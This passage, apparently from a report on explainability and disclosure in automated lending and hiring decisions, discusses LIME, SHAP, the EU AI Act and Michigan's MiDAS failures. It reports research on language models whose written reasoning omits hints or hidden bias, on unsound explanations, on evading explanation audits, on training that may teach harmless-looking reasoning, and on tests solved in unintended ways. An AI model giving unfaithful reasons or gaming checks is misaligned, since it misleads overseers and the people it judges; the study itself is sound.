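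Some surrogates approximate the complex model only for people similar to one applicant. LIME, a widely used method, generates fictional applicants who differ slightly from the real one, scores them with the complex model, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. The lender has to choose how much the fictional applicants may differ. Because LIME generates them at random, running it twice can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

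### Dividing a score among the inputs

SHAP, another popular method, takes the difference between one person's score and an average score and divides it among the inputs. It is based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players.

The division is easy for the lender's points table. Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000, owes €8,000 and has been at the same address for 60 months, for a total of 172 points. Our applicant has 80. Of the 92-point gap, 40 points come from her lower income, 12 from her higher debt and 40 from her shorter time at the address.

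These figures depend on whom the lender compares her with. Suppose the average newcomer to the country also earns €30,000 and has been at the same address for 20 months, but owes €8,000. Compared with other newcomers, the applicant is only 12 points behind, and her debt accounts for the whole gap. Both calculations are correct. A lender that would rather not discuss time at an address could choose the comparison with newcomers, and the applicant would probably never know that the lender could have chosen a different one.

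In a more complicated model, the effect of one input depends on the others. SHAP deals with this by filling in the applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much each changes the average score, and averaging over every possible order. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for the SHAP value of input *j*:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

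where:

- d is the number of inputs;
- S is a set of inputs that does not include *j*, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum runs over every such set;
- v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values;
- the fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*.

With 200 inputs there are too many sets to go through one by one, so software uses shortcuts or estimates. Versions also differ in how they calculate v(S). Popoola and Sheppard average over people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S, while a more common version combines her values with everyone else's. With their method, an input that the model ignores can still get credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

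Even exact SHAP values do not show what would happen if a fact changed. Suppose one model gives people a 13% chance of default if they have both large debts and a recent move, and 5% otherwise. Another model gives 13% to anyone with either. An applicant with large debts and a recent move scores 13% under the two models. To explain her score, SHAP can start from someone with neither, who scores 5%, and add her two facts one at a time. Under the "both" model, the first fact adds nothing and the second adds 8 percentage points. Under the "either" model, the first adds 8 points and the second adds nothing. SHAP averages over the two possible orders, so each fact gets 4 points under each model. Yet if she paid off her debts, she would get the loan under the "both" model and still be refused under the "either" model.

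In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show that this problem disappears if the model is *additive*, meaning that its result is a sum of contributions that each depend on only one input. The lender's points are additive, but most complex models are not. In a medical example, a plot of SHAP values seemed to show that the predicted risk of heart disease rose with age. But when the researchers increased one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. SHAP values are therefore easiest to interpret for models that people could have read without them, though a complex model may be nearly additive among people who resemble each other.

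### Choosing between explanations

Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP can rank the same inputs differently, partly because they measure different things. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, recommend trying several methods, since agreement between them is some evidence that they are right, but note that most current methods do not guarantee a correct explanation and that there is no established way to resolve a disagreement. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) presents instability as an unavoidable result of replacing a complex function with a simpler one. That seems too strong, since SHAP values for the lender's points table change smoothly from one applicant to the next. The paper's better point is that someone who contests a decision by disputing a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, so the company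 can reply that the model itself works differently.

A dishonest company can hide discrimination from the methods used to explain its model. Popoola and Sheppard review experiments in which researchers did this with both LIME and SHAP. These methods test a model with made-up combinations of facts, many of which don't resemble any real person. A company can add a component that recognises such combinations and sends them to a harmless model, while the discriminatory model decides about real applicants. An auditor who has only the explanations would find nothing wrong. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no post-hoc explanation method can certify that a model treats groups fairly.

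The AI Act does not name an explanation method, so companies have to choose one. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether a method assigns importance to inputs that had no influence and whether it gives similar explanations for similar people. They weighted these ratings by what they believe the act requires for technical documentation (Article 11), for instructions to deployers and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14), and for explanations to affected people (Article 86). SHAP scored highest in all three cases, with 0.76, 0.84 and 0.80 out of 1. LIME got no rating above 3, and got a 1 for stability.

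These scores are a rough guide. The researchers had ChatGPT draft them and then revised every one, and they warn that a high score does not prove compliance. They gave SHAP the maximum score for identifying the inputs that influence a result, provided that the software calculates the values exactly. The two 13% models show that an explanation can deserve that score and still tell an applicant nothing about what she should do.

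### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues suggest that companies should attach an *explanation card* to each explanation, stating what people can and cannot conclude from it. In their loan example, based on old German credit data, a refused applicant receives advice to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, this advice holds only if she does not open a current account and keeps her savings above 100 marks. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also describes the similar applicants who would get the same advice.

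The warning about the current account could save her from a second refusal. It would also give an auditor a reason to ask why opening one should count against her.

A card for SHAP values is more technical. The company takes the 50 people most similar to the person concerned, changes one input for each of them, and shows the range of changes in their predictions. If the range is wide, the card includes a warning not to use the SHAP values to predict what a change would do. The applicant who scored 13% could use a card like this to find out whether paying off her debts would help.

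Cards put the burden on the company, which has access to the model, instead of expecting the applicant to know the weaknesses of each method. But Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the cards. Their loan card describes a single decision tree, and a card for 1,000 trees might contain so many exceptions that it would be of little use. Even that would be informative, because the company would have to admit that it had no simple explanation.

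### Whether the decision was wrong

A reliable account of how the model works may not show whether the lender should have approved the loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines the common idea that people can find mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose a LIME explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. She might reasonably take this as a sign that the model is faulty.

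The three researchers proved that even if her intuition is right and LIME's approximation is close enough, she has shown only that the model's estimates are wrong for somebody with facts similar to hers. Counterfactuals and *Anchors* (short rules that almost always lead to the same decision for similar people) support a slightly stronger conclusion. They can show that the model makes a wrong decision in a case similar to hers, but her own refusal may still be correct. The proofs do not cover SHAP, although a footnote argues that one version of it would do no better because it depends on predictions for people very unlike the applicant.

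Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give her good grounds to contest the decision. The first is that her data are wrong, though *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that counterfactuals are poor at revealing this. The second is relevant evidence that the model did not use, such as her savings. The third is that equally good models disagree about her. To check this, the lender could refit its complex model 100 times, varying arbitrary choices such as the random numbers it uses in training. If 60 of the resulting models refuse her and 40 approve her, then at least 40 of them are wrong about her, whichever decision is right.

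That does not prove that she would repay, or that the lender's model is one of the models that are wrong. But the lender would find it hard to defend a firm refusal that depended on a random number. It could tell her that the figure is 40 in 100 without revealing anything about its method, and she could see why that matters without statistical training.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

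Some organisations now use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to screen job applications. An employer can give the model a CV and ask for a rating with reasons. The reasons will usually read well, but the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, so they may not describe what produced the rating.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes *incomplete* explanations, which leave out factors that influenced the answer, from *unsound* ones, which cite factors that did not. In one of its examples, a model compares two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and gives the woman a 74% chance of being more qualified. If the candidates' sex affected that figure and the model's explanation mentioned only her problem-solving skills, the explanation would be incomplete. A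 researcher can test whether sex affected the figure by swapping the candidates' sexes and changing nothing else.

Experiments of this kind have found many omissions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Karvonen and Marks ran a test closer to real hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). When they added realistic details about the employer, several leading models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models could infer a candidate's race from clues such as the college attended, and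 their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

Stated reasons still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict a language model's behavior with and without its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. An explanation can therefore carry information about a model's criteria and still omit the factor an applicant most needs to know.

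Employers can check whether a hiring model's stated reasons match the CV more easily than whether they reflect the model's internal computation. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares reasons with CVs in an audit of hiring systems. This check would catch a model that rejected an applicant for lacking a degree she has. According to the paper, the audit does not establish whether the reasons reflect the model's internal computation.

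A company might instead calculate SHAP values for a conventional model and have a language model put them into plain prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this and found that the language models copied at least 90% of the applicants' facts correctly. They were less reliable about whether a fact had counted for or against the person. One large model got this right between 81% and 97% of the time, depending on the dataset. Of these mistakes across the study, 86% presented a favourable fact as a reason for the bad result. For instance, when a student's three most influential facts all pointed towards passing but the system had predicted failure, the language model made up a justification for the failure. Software could catch such errors before anyone reads the text, because the SHAP values already show whether each fact counted for or against the person.

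People might also get worse explanations because of who they are. Veldanda gave five language models 80 scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgments. Each scenario stated a decision, and the model had to explain it once for each of two people who differed only in characteristics such as sex, race or religion. The explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, which included length, tone and reading level. But the test counted differences in either direction, so almost any change of wording would have contributed to the result.

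The study's comparisons between groups are more useful and much less dramatic. Only 4 of 25 average differences were statistically significant. Women got explanations about 17 words longer than men did, with more separate reasons. Muslims got fewer separate reasons than Christians, in slightly harder language, but this comparison rested on only eight scenarios. None of the differences by race or age was significant. These results justify checking a system before using it, but they do not show that language models generally give minorities worse explanations.

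### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research studies a model's internal calculations rather than relying on the model's own account. In models whose internals they could access, Karvonen and Marks found patterns in the internal numbers that corresponded to race and sex. When they neutralised these patterns, the differences in interview rates always fell below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. This is much better evidence than a model's stated reason, because changing the patterns changed the result.

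Researchers can also trace some of the steps that lead to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by estimating the rough size of the sum and separately working out its last digit. The model's explanation, when asked how it had done this, described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

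Interpretability can help an auditor answer a specific question, such as whether race affects a hiring model's ratings, but it cannot yet provide a full list of reasons for each rejected applicant. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually lacks. In that case, the developer would have to run the tests or let an auditor run them.

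### Using only readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should avoid the problem by using only models that people can read. A simplified explanation is bound to be wrong for some people, and the person reading it cannot tell whether she is one of them. Unreadable models also make it harder to notice mistakes in the data. An error like the lender's loan to a person with no income is one anyone can find in a points table, but it might go unnoticed for years in a model with 1,000 trees.

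Her argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin holds that they usually are when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, such as income and debt. Many models often predict about equally well on such data, and some are likely to be simple. In one of her examples, a model with three rules predicted new arrests on records from Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret tool in the *Loomis* case. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A reader can see at once that it treats young men differently from young women, and can object to that.

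Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an unreadable model if a readable one performs as well. Rudin's weaker alternative would require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would have been.

The usual objection to readable models is that they sacrifice accuracy, which also harms people, since a less accurate lender refuses more borrowers who would have repaid. Recent evidence suggests that the sacrifice is often small. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of additive model with seven other common types on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But unreadable models are still improving. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported that a neural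 network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Additive models can also be hard to read. One with 200 inputs is, even if each of its curves is simple.

The lender can measure the difference for its own loans. Suppose the points table and the complex model would each approve 8,500 of 10,000 applicants, and 425 of the borrowers approved by the points table would default, compared with 400 for the complex model. If each loan is €3,000, the 25 fewer defaults would save the lender at most €75,000. That seems a poor reason to give 1,500 refused people an explanation that may be wrong. A much larger difference would make a stronger case for the complex model. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, the lender would at least have to disclose it.

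Her argument is harder to apply to text and images, where no readable model performs nearly as well as the best unreadable ones. Even then, an unreadable model can extract the information and a readable one can make the decision. A lender could use a language model to find an applicant's income and debts in her bank statements, show her the figures so she can correct them, and then calculate her score with the points table.

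## Recorded failures in training and testing

Explaining how a model works does not show how often the model is wrong. Developers usually learn something about its errors before anyone uses the system, so it seems natural to require them to disclose the failures they recorded. But "training failure" has no settled definition. An engineer might take it to mean a computer crash, while a discrimination lawyer might take it to mean that the model kept misjudging a group of people. Researchers have paid the subject little attention. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of 219 papers, found that most work on explanation concerns systems already in use, and much less concerns training or audits before release.

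The term could mean any of five things:

| What went wrong | Record it leaves | Who keeps it | Use to an affected person | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training run crashed or *diverged*, meaning that the model got worse instead of better | Machine logs, engineers' notes | Developer | Almost none | Little, unless the repair changed the data or the model |
| The developer found flaws in the data or labels | Cleaning records, datasheet | Developer | Shows whether cases like hers are missing or wrong | Shows which groups the flaws affect |
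| The model was wrong about test cases | Test reports | Developer, sometimes the deployer | Shows how often the model wrongly refuses people like her | Shows whether some groups fare worse |
| The developer rejected a version of the model | Experiment results, minutes, emails | Developer, often informally | Shows whether a version existed that might have treated her better | Shows what the developer gave up by not using it |
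| Staff noticed unwanted behaviour during training | Transcripts, monitoring reports | Developer | Little directly | Shows which other evidence about the model to distrust |

Flaws in the data belong in the datasheet. The other four kinds of failure need separate treatment, because a rule that required companies to report "training failures" without specifying which kinds could produce thousands of pages about hardware faults while leaving out applicants who were wrongly refused.

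### Crashed runs

Fitting the hypothetical lender's formula takes seconds, so nobody would record a failed attempt. Training a large language model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and failures are frequent. A talk on sam.onl (2026) reports 419 failures in 54 days when Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, or about one every three hours. Meta still kept its effective training time above 90%, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*.

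In 2022, Meta published an unusually full record of training problems with OPT-175B, a language model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe two months of hardware failures on a cluster of 992 processors. The engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and they estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. When the model diverged, they went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the model's numbers. They also tried a different method of making those adjustments, but progress stalled and they switched back. The team released its logbook, which is 114 pages long according to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

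Zhang and colleagues explain that earlier publications generally left such details out, partly because testing the effect of every change made during a run would cost too much. They also wanted to show the full resources that training requires. They estimated the final model's carbon emissions at 75 tons, or roughly twice that with trial runs and downtime included.

The logbook is therefore useful to engineers and to anyone studying the energy use of AI, but it would not help someone whose job application an OPT-based system had rejected. That person would learn more from the paper's test results, in which OPT-175B showed stronger stereotypes than GPT-3 in seven of nine categories, including gender, race and age.

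Training crashes matter to a person the system decides about only when the developer's response to them changes the model. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of a large text collection, some of them because they seemed to make training unstable, so an engineering problem affected what the model learned from. They rightly say this in their description of the training data, where a reader would look for it. A developer should disclose changes like this one, but there is no good reason to require it to publish a list of routine failed runs.

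### Errors on test cases

Suppose the lender tests its model on 10,000 past applicants. All of them received loans, so the lender knows that 800 defaulted and 9,200 repaid. The model would have refused 1,500 of them, of whom 500 defaulted. The other 1,000 repaid, so the model would have wrongly refused 10.9% of the 9,200 applicants who repaid.

The lender could also report that the model was right about 8,700 of the 10,000 applicants, an accuracy of 87%, but approving everybody would have been right 92% of the time. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it gives equal weight to refusing someone who would have repaid and approving someone who defaults, and many more applicants repay than default.

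The 10.9% is a better figure, but it conceals a large difference by age:

| | Under 25 | 25 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Repaid | 880 | 8,320 | 9,200 |
| Repaid, but the model would have refused them | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |
| Share of repayers wrongly refused | 35% | 8.3% | 10.9% |

Among applicants who would repay, the model refuses those under 25 about four times as often as those 25 or over. The average error rate hardly shows this because nine in ten applicants are 25 or over. The model does not use age as an input, but it counts lower income and a recent move against applicants, and young people tend to have both.

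Young borrowers in this sample defaulted more often than the others (12% compared with 7.6%), which could explain part of the gap. If a group contains a larger share of risky borrowers, even a good model will usually give high scores to more of its members, including some who would have repaid.

To judge that reply, a regulator needs each group's average score as well as its default rate. If the model gave the under-25s an average 12% chance of default, its estimate was right for the group as a whole, but it was poor at telling safe borrowers from risky ones. The lender might do better with other information, such as whether applicants pay their rent on time. If the average score was 18%, the model overestimated young people's risk, and the lender is turning away good customers because of a mistake it could correct.

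A useful disclosure would therefore include:

- for each important group, how many people the model would have approved and refused, and how many of each repaid;
- the average score and the actual default rate in each group;
- the threshold, since moving it changes all the error rates;
- the dates of the loans, what counted as default, and how the lender chose the people in the test.

The last item matters because the test, like the training data, leaves out anyone the staff had already refused. The number of people in each group matters too. The 35% is accurate to within about 3 percentage points with 880 young repayers, but with 50 the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 50%.

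In the test, two-thirds of the people the model would have refused repaid their loans. This would probably shock a refused applicant. A disclosure should explain beside the figure that a lender using a 10% threshold knowingly turns away many people who would probably repay, so the figure does not mean that the model is broken. A 24-year-old who reads the disclosure still cannot tell whether the model was wrong about her, but the 35% gives her a decent reason to ask for a human review.

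### Rejected versions

Developers usually build more than one model. Suppose the lender tried 20 versions and kept the one that would have lost it the least money. If it compared all 20 on the same 10,000 applicants, the winner probably did well partly by luck, and its results will look better than its later performance. The lender should say how many versions it compared and test the winner on new cases.

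A rejected version might also have been fairer. Suppose one ignored how long applicants had lived at their address. It would have refused 180 of the 880 young people who would have repaid, instead of 310, without refusing more of the older ones. But it would also have approved 30 more people who defaulted, costing the lender at most €90,000 at €3,000 a loan. A regulator might well ask whether saving this money justified refusing 130 more young people who would have repaid, but it can ask only if somebody kept the results.

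Companies have a reason not to keep records of failures in training and testing. In US employment law, for example, an employer can lose a discrimination case because it refused to adopt an alternative that served its needs and excluded fewer people, and a file of rejected versions of a system is a list of possible alternatives.

### Unwanted behaviour during training

Developers of large language models also watch how a model behaves during training, and some report what they see in a *system card*, a long document they publish with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, has a section on "answer thrashing", in which the model gives a wrong answer, seems to recognise the mistake, and struggles to correct it. Third-party notes on the card, *Answer Thrashing*, put the frequency at about 0.01% of transcripts.

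A developer's mistake can matter more than a model's odd behaviour. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This works best if training does not reward reasoning that looks good, because a model rewarded for it might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a technical error had exposed some of the model's reasoning to the signal used to judge its behaviour in training. The error affected a small number of episodes, mostly near the end of training. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, recounts this error and a larger one. The larger error, which Anthropic disclosed in a later report on Claude Mythos, exposed about 8% of the reasoning. It also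 affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time.

An employer that screens CVs with such a model might keep the written reasoning as its record of why it rejected an applicant. The employer ought to know that training may have influenced how the reasoning reads. The applicant can do little with this information herself, but a regulator could give the reasoning less weight and test the model's decisions directly.

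The cards also contain corrections. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on a web-search test from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more questions that the model had solved in a way the test did not intend. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admitted that it had wrongly described which public puzzles it trained the model on, which included the test puzzles as well as the training ones. The reported scores came from a private set. These corrections are minor, but dated corrections show readers which figures have changed and why. A lender that discovers a mistake in its test sample should also publish a dated correction.

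### From model cards to the AI Act

System cards grew out of the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a page or two that a developer publishes with a model, describing its intended uses, the uses to avoid, how the developer tested it, and its known limitations. It also breaks down the test results by group and by combinations of groups. One example card in the paper, for software that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender together, which can reveal a problem with older men, say, that separate figures for men and for older people would hide.

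Model cards are voluntary, so a developer can leave out the worst row of the table. The AI Act makes similar information compulsory for high-risk systems, although these duties have no practical effect before December 2027:

| Provision | What it requires | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | Test methods, data and measures, including possible discriminatory effects; test logs; test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed; accuracy for particular groups | Authorities, and notified bodies where the act involves them |
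| Articles 13 and 15 | Level of accuracy, and circumstances that could reduce it, in the instructions for use; performance for particular groups "when appropriate" | Deployer |
| Article 18 | Keeping the technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market | Authorities |
| Article 19 | Keeping automatic logs for at least six months | The developer, where it controls them; authorities can ask |
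| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Authorities |

The signature is useful because it gives a regulator someone to question about the figures. Article 74, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended act, gives regulators stronger powers. They get full access to the documentation and to the training and testing data, as far as their work requires it. A regulator could therefore rerun the lender's test and break down the results by age, even if the lender never had. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For banks, the regulator is normally the financial supervisor, and it must keep what it learns confidential.

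The affected person has no right to any of these documents. She may be able to find the instructions for use, because Annex VIII of the act as passed in 2024 requires developers to upload them to a public database, except for systems used in policing, migration and border control. But to find figures for her group there, she would have to know which system the lender used, and the developer would have to have considered it "appropriate" to include them.

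The act also requires little about versions that nobody used. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. If the lender builds a model, discovers that it misjudges young people and abandons it, the act does not require a record. For a system that reaches the market, Annex IV requires documentation of the main design choices and trade-offs, but a developer could provide this without listing the versions it rejected.

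Once a system is in use, a *serious incident* includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a lending model could count. The deadline for reporting one is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority informs the public bodies responsible for fundamental rights. Article 73 does not require anyone to inform the people harmed. A 35% rate of wrongful refusals does not count as an incident until someone concludes that it broke the law.

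### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked:

1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what employers reported and what people had claimed.
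2. When it found one, it sent the person a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
3. If she did not answer in time, MiDAS found that she had intentionally misled the agency. It made the same finding if she chose certain answers, even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. It demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If she did not pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

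MiDAS could not determine intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account and received a demand for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. The court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules that the agency had written, so it was never trained, and the AI Act's definition of AI would probably not cover it. But the agency could have measured how often the system was wrong.

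The error figures came out only after the agency had switched off the automatic findings:

| Published | Cases examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Fraud findings that went before a judge | Judges upheld 8% |
| December 2016 | 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged | 93% were not fraud |
| August 2017 | 40,195 findings made by computer, without an appeal | Agency reversed 85% |
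| August 2017 | 22,589 findings begun by computer and referred to an investigator, without an appeal | Agency reversed 44% |

The 8% figure comes from the state's Auditor General, as reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). It is weak evidence about the cases nobody appealed, since people with a good defence were probably more likely to appeal. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which nobody had appealed. Many people had learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal.

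The 93% figure became the best known after Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it, but it covers less than half of the flagged cases, according to the counts in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The most complete figures are in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Of the findings that nobody had appealed, the agency reversed 85% of those made by the computer alone and 44% of those made with an investigator, or about 70% overall. Either the investigators helped or they received cases with better evidence, but a process that gets 44% of its fraud findings wrong is still terrible.

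The agency also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. If it had tested only whether MiDAS could detect overpayments, the results might have looked quite good. An error rate is hard to interpret unless the organisation also says what it counted as an error.

The agency could have tested its rules properly at little expense. Before the launch, it could have run them on a few hundred old cases that experienced investigators had already decided. After the launch, staff could have re-examined 400 randomly chosen findings, enough to estimate an error rate of 85% to within about 4 percentage points. If the agency had published the result in early 2014, claimants' lawyers and legislators could have pressed it to stop more than a year earlier.

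I can't be sure that the agency would have acted on a published error rate. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* shows that it already had warnings. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". A manager testified that he and Geskey had investigated whether the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and had found that it did not. The director turned off the automatic findings only after staff told her the system found fraud too often. These warnings all stayed inside the agency, whereas a published error rate would have reached people with a strong reason to act on it.

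In 2017 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action settled for a further $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000.

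### Whether disclosure discourages record-keeping

If companies have to disclose the failures they record, they may record fewer. The lender's lawyers might advise it never to calculate wrongful refusals by age, because a record of the 35% figure would help anyone who sued.

People who warn about problems or report their own errors can reasonably worry about being sued or criticized. Geskey had warned against the rules, but people harmed by MiDAS still sued him. He remained a defendant until June 2023, when an appeal court ruled for him and the former director because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Sutton, 2023). Anthropic's reports about its training errors gave its critics the evidence for calling its processes inadequate. A competitor that made the same errors without reporting them would have avoided that criticism.

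Aviation has dealt with a similar problem. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after a misunderstanding about its approach, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to a regulator that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. The regulator may not use the reports to punish people, except after accidents or crimes, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

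This protection is too narrow to support the objection. It encourages individuals to report mistakes and near misses that the authorities might otherwise never hear about, but airlines must still report accidents, investigators publish the causes, and the victims' families can sue.

The nearest equivalent in AI would protect an engineer who reports that a test went wrong, or a company that finds a dangerous fault and fixes it before release. A regulator could reasonably keep such reports confidential and promise not to punish the people who file them. I would extend this protection to most records of rejected versions, because nobody has yet suffered from those versions and other developers could learn from the records. The error rates of a model that already decides about people are more like an airline's accident record, and the case for keeping them secret is much weaker.

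A duty to run a specified test and publish the result is better than a duty to disclose all *known* failures, which rewards a company for not looking. If a company doesn't publish the result of a required test, anyone can see that it is missing. The lender would have to count wrongful refusals by age even if it would rather not know the answer. The words "when appropriate" in Article 13 are unfortunate because they let a developer decide that figures for particular groups are unnecessary.

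Publishing the figures would probably lead to some more lawsuits. Some would be unfounded. For instance, a lawyer might claim the model is defective because two-thirds of refused applicants would have repaid. But if the lender is breaking discrimination law, its young applicants should be able to find out and sue.

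## Significant predictions and the reasons for a decision

Test reports describe what a model did in thousands of past cases. A refused applicant also wants to know about her own case, in which the hypothetical lender's formula predicted a 14.2% chance of default. But organisations make enormous numbers of predictions, most of which affect nobody, so a duty to disclose "significant" predictions has to define "significant".

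### Which predictions count

A prediction is most clearly significant when it decides somebody's case. The 14.2% prediction did, because the lender refuses anyone at 10% or more. It would not have done so if the lender had used it only to work out how much money to set aside for bad loans. Results short of an outright refusal can matter too. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains that Colorado's new act also counts a materially worse price or worse terms than similar people get, if they are likely to limit someone's access to the service.

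A prediction can also matter because its maker passes it on. Suppose a credit agency sends the applicant's score to a bank, a landlord and a phone company. Each applies its own threshold, so one mistake can lead all three to refuse her, and the agency may never learn of the refusals. She needs to know who received the score as well as what it was.

Significance is much harder to judge if it means that a prediction turned out badly wrong, as some people would define it. Even if the applicant would have repaid, 14.2% could still be a good estimate, since about six in seven people with that score should repay. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Being wrong is therefore a poor test for deciding whom to inform, but a good one for deciding what to investigate. If one in ten of the borrowers the model gave a 2% chance of default went on to default, the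 lender should find out why.

For a prediction that settles a case or goes to somebody else, a useful disclosure would cover:

- what exactly the model predicts, for instance being 90 days late at any time in the first two years;
- what kind of applicant and loan the developer built it for;
- the prediction itself, and how certain it is;
- the threshold, and who chose it;
- what follows, such as a refusal, a higher interest rate or an entry that other lenders can see.

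The 14.2% is the estimated chance that she won't repay, and that estimate could itself be off. To see how far off, the lender could draw 50,000 loans at random from its 50,000 old ones, allowing repeats, refit the formula to them and score her again. If it does this 1,000 times and 950 of the scores fall between 12% and 17%, a slightly different set of past borrowers would hardly have helped her. If 950 fall between 8% and 21%, a slightly different set might have got her the loan. Either range would be too narrow if the old loans don't represent people like her well, because every redrawn set comes from the same records.

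### Predicting cost instead of illness

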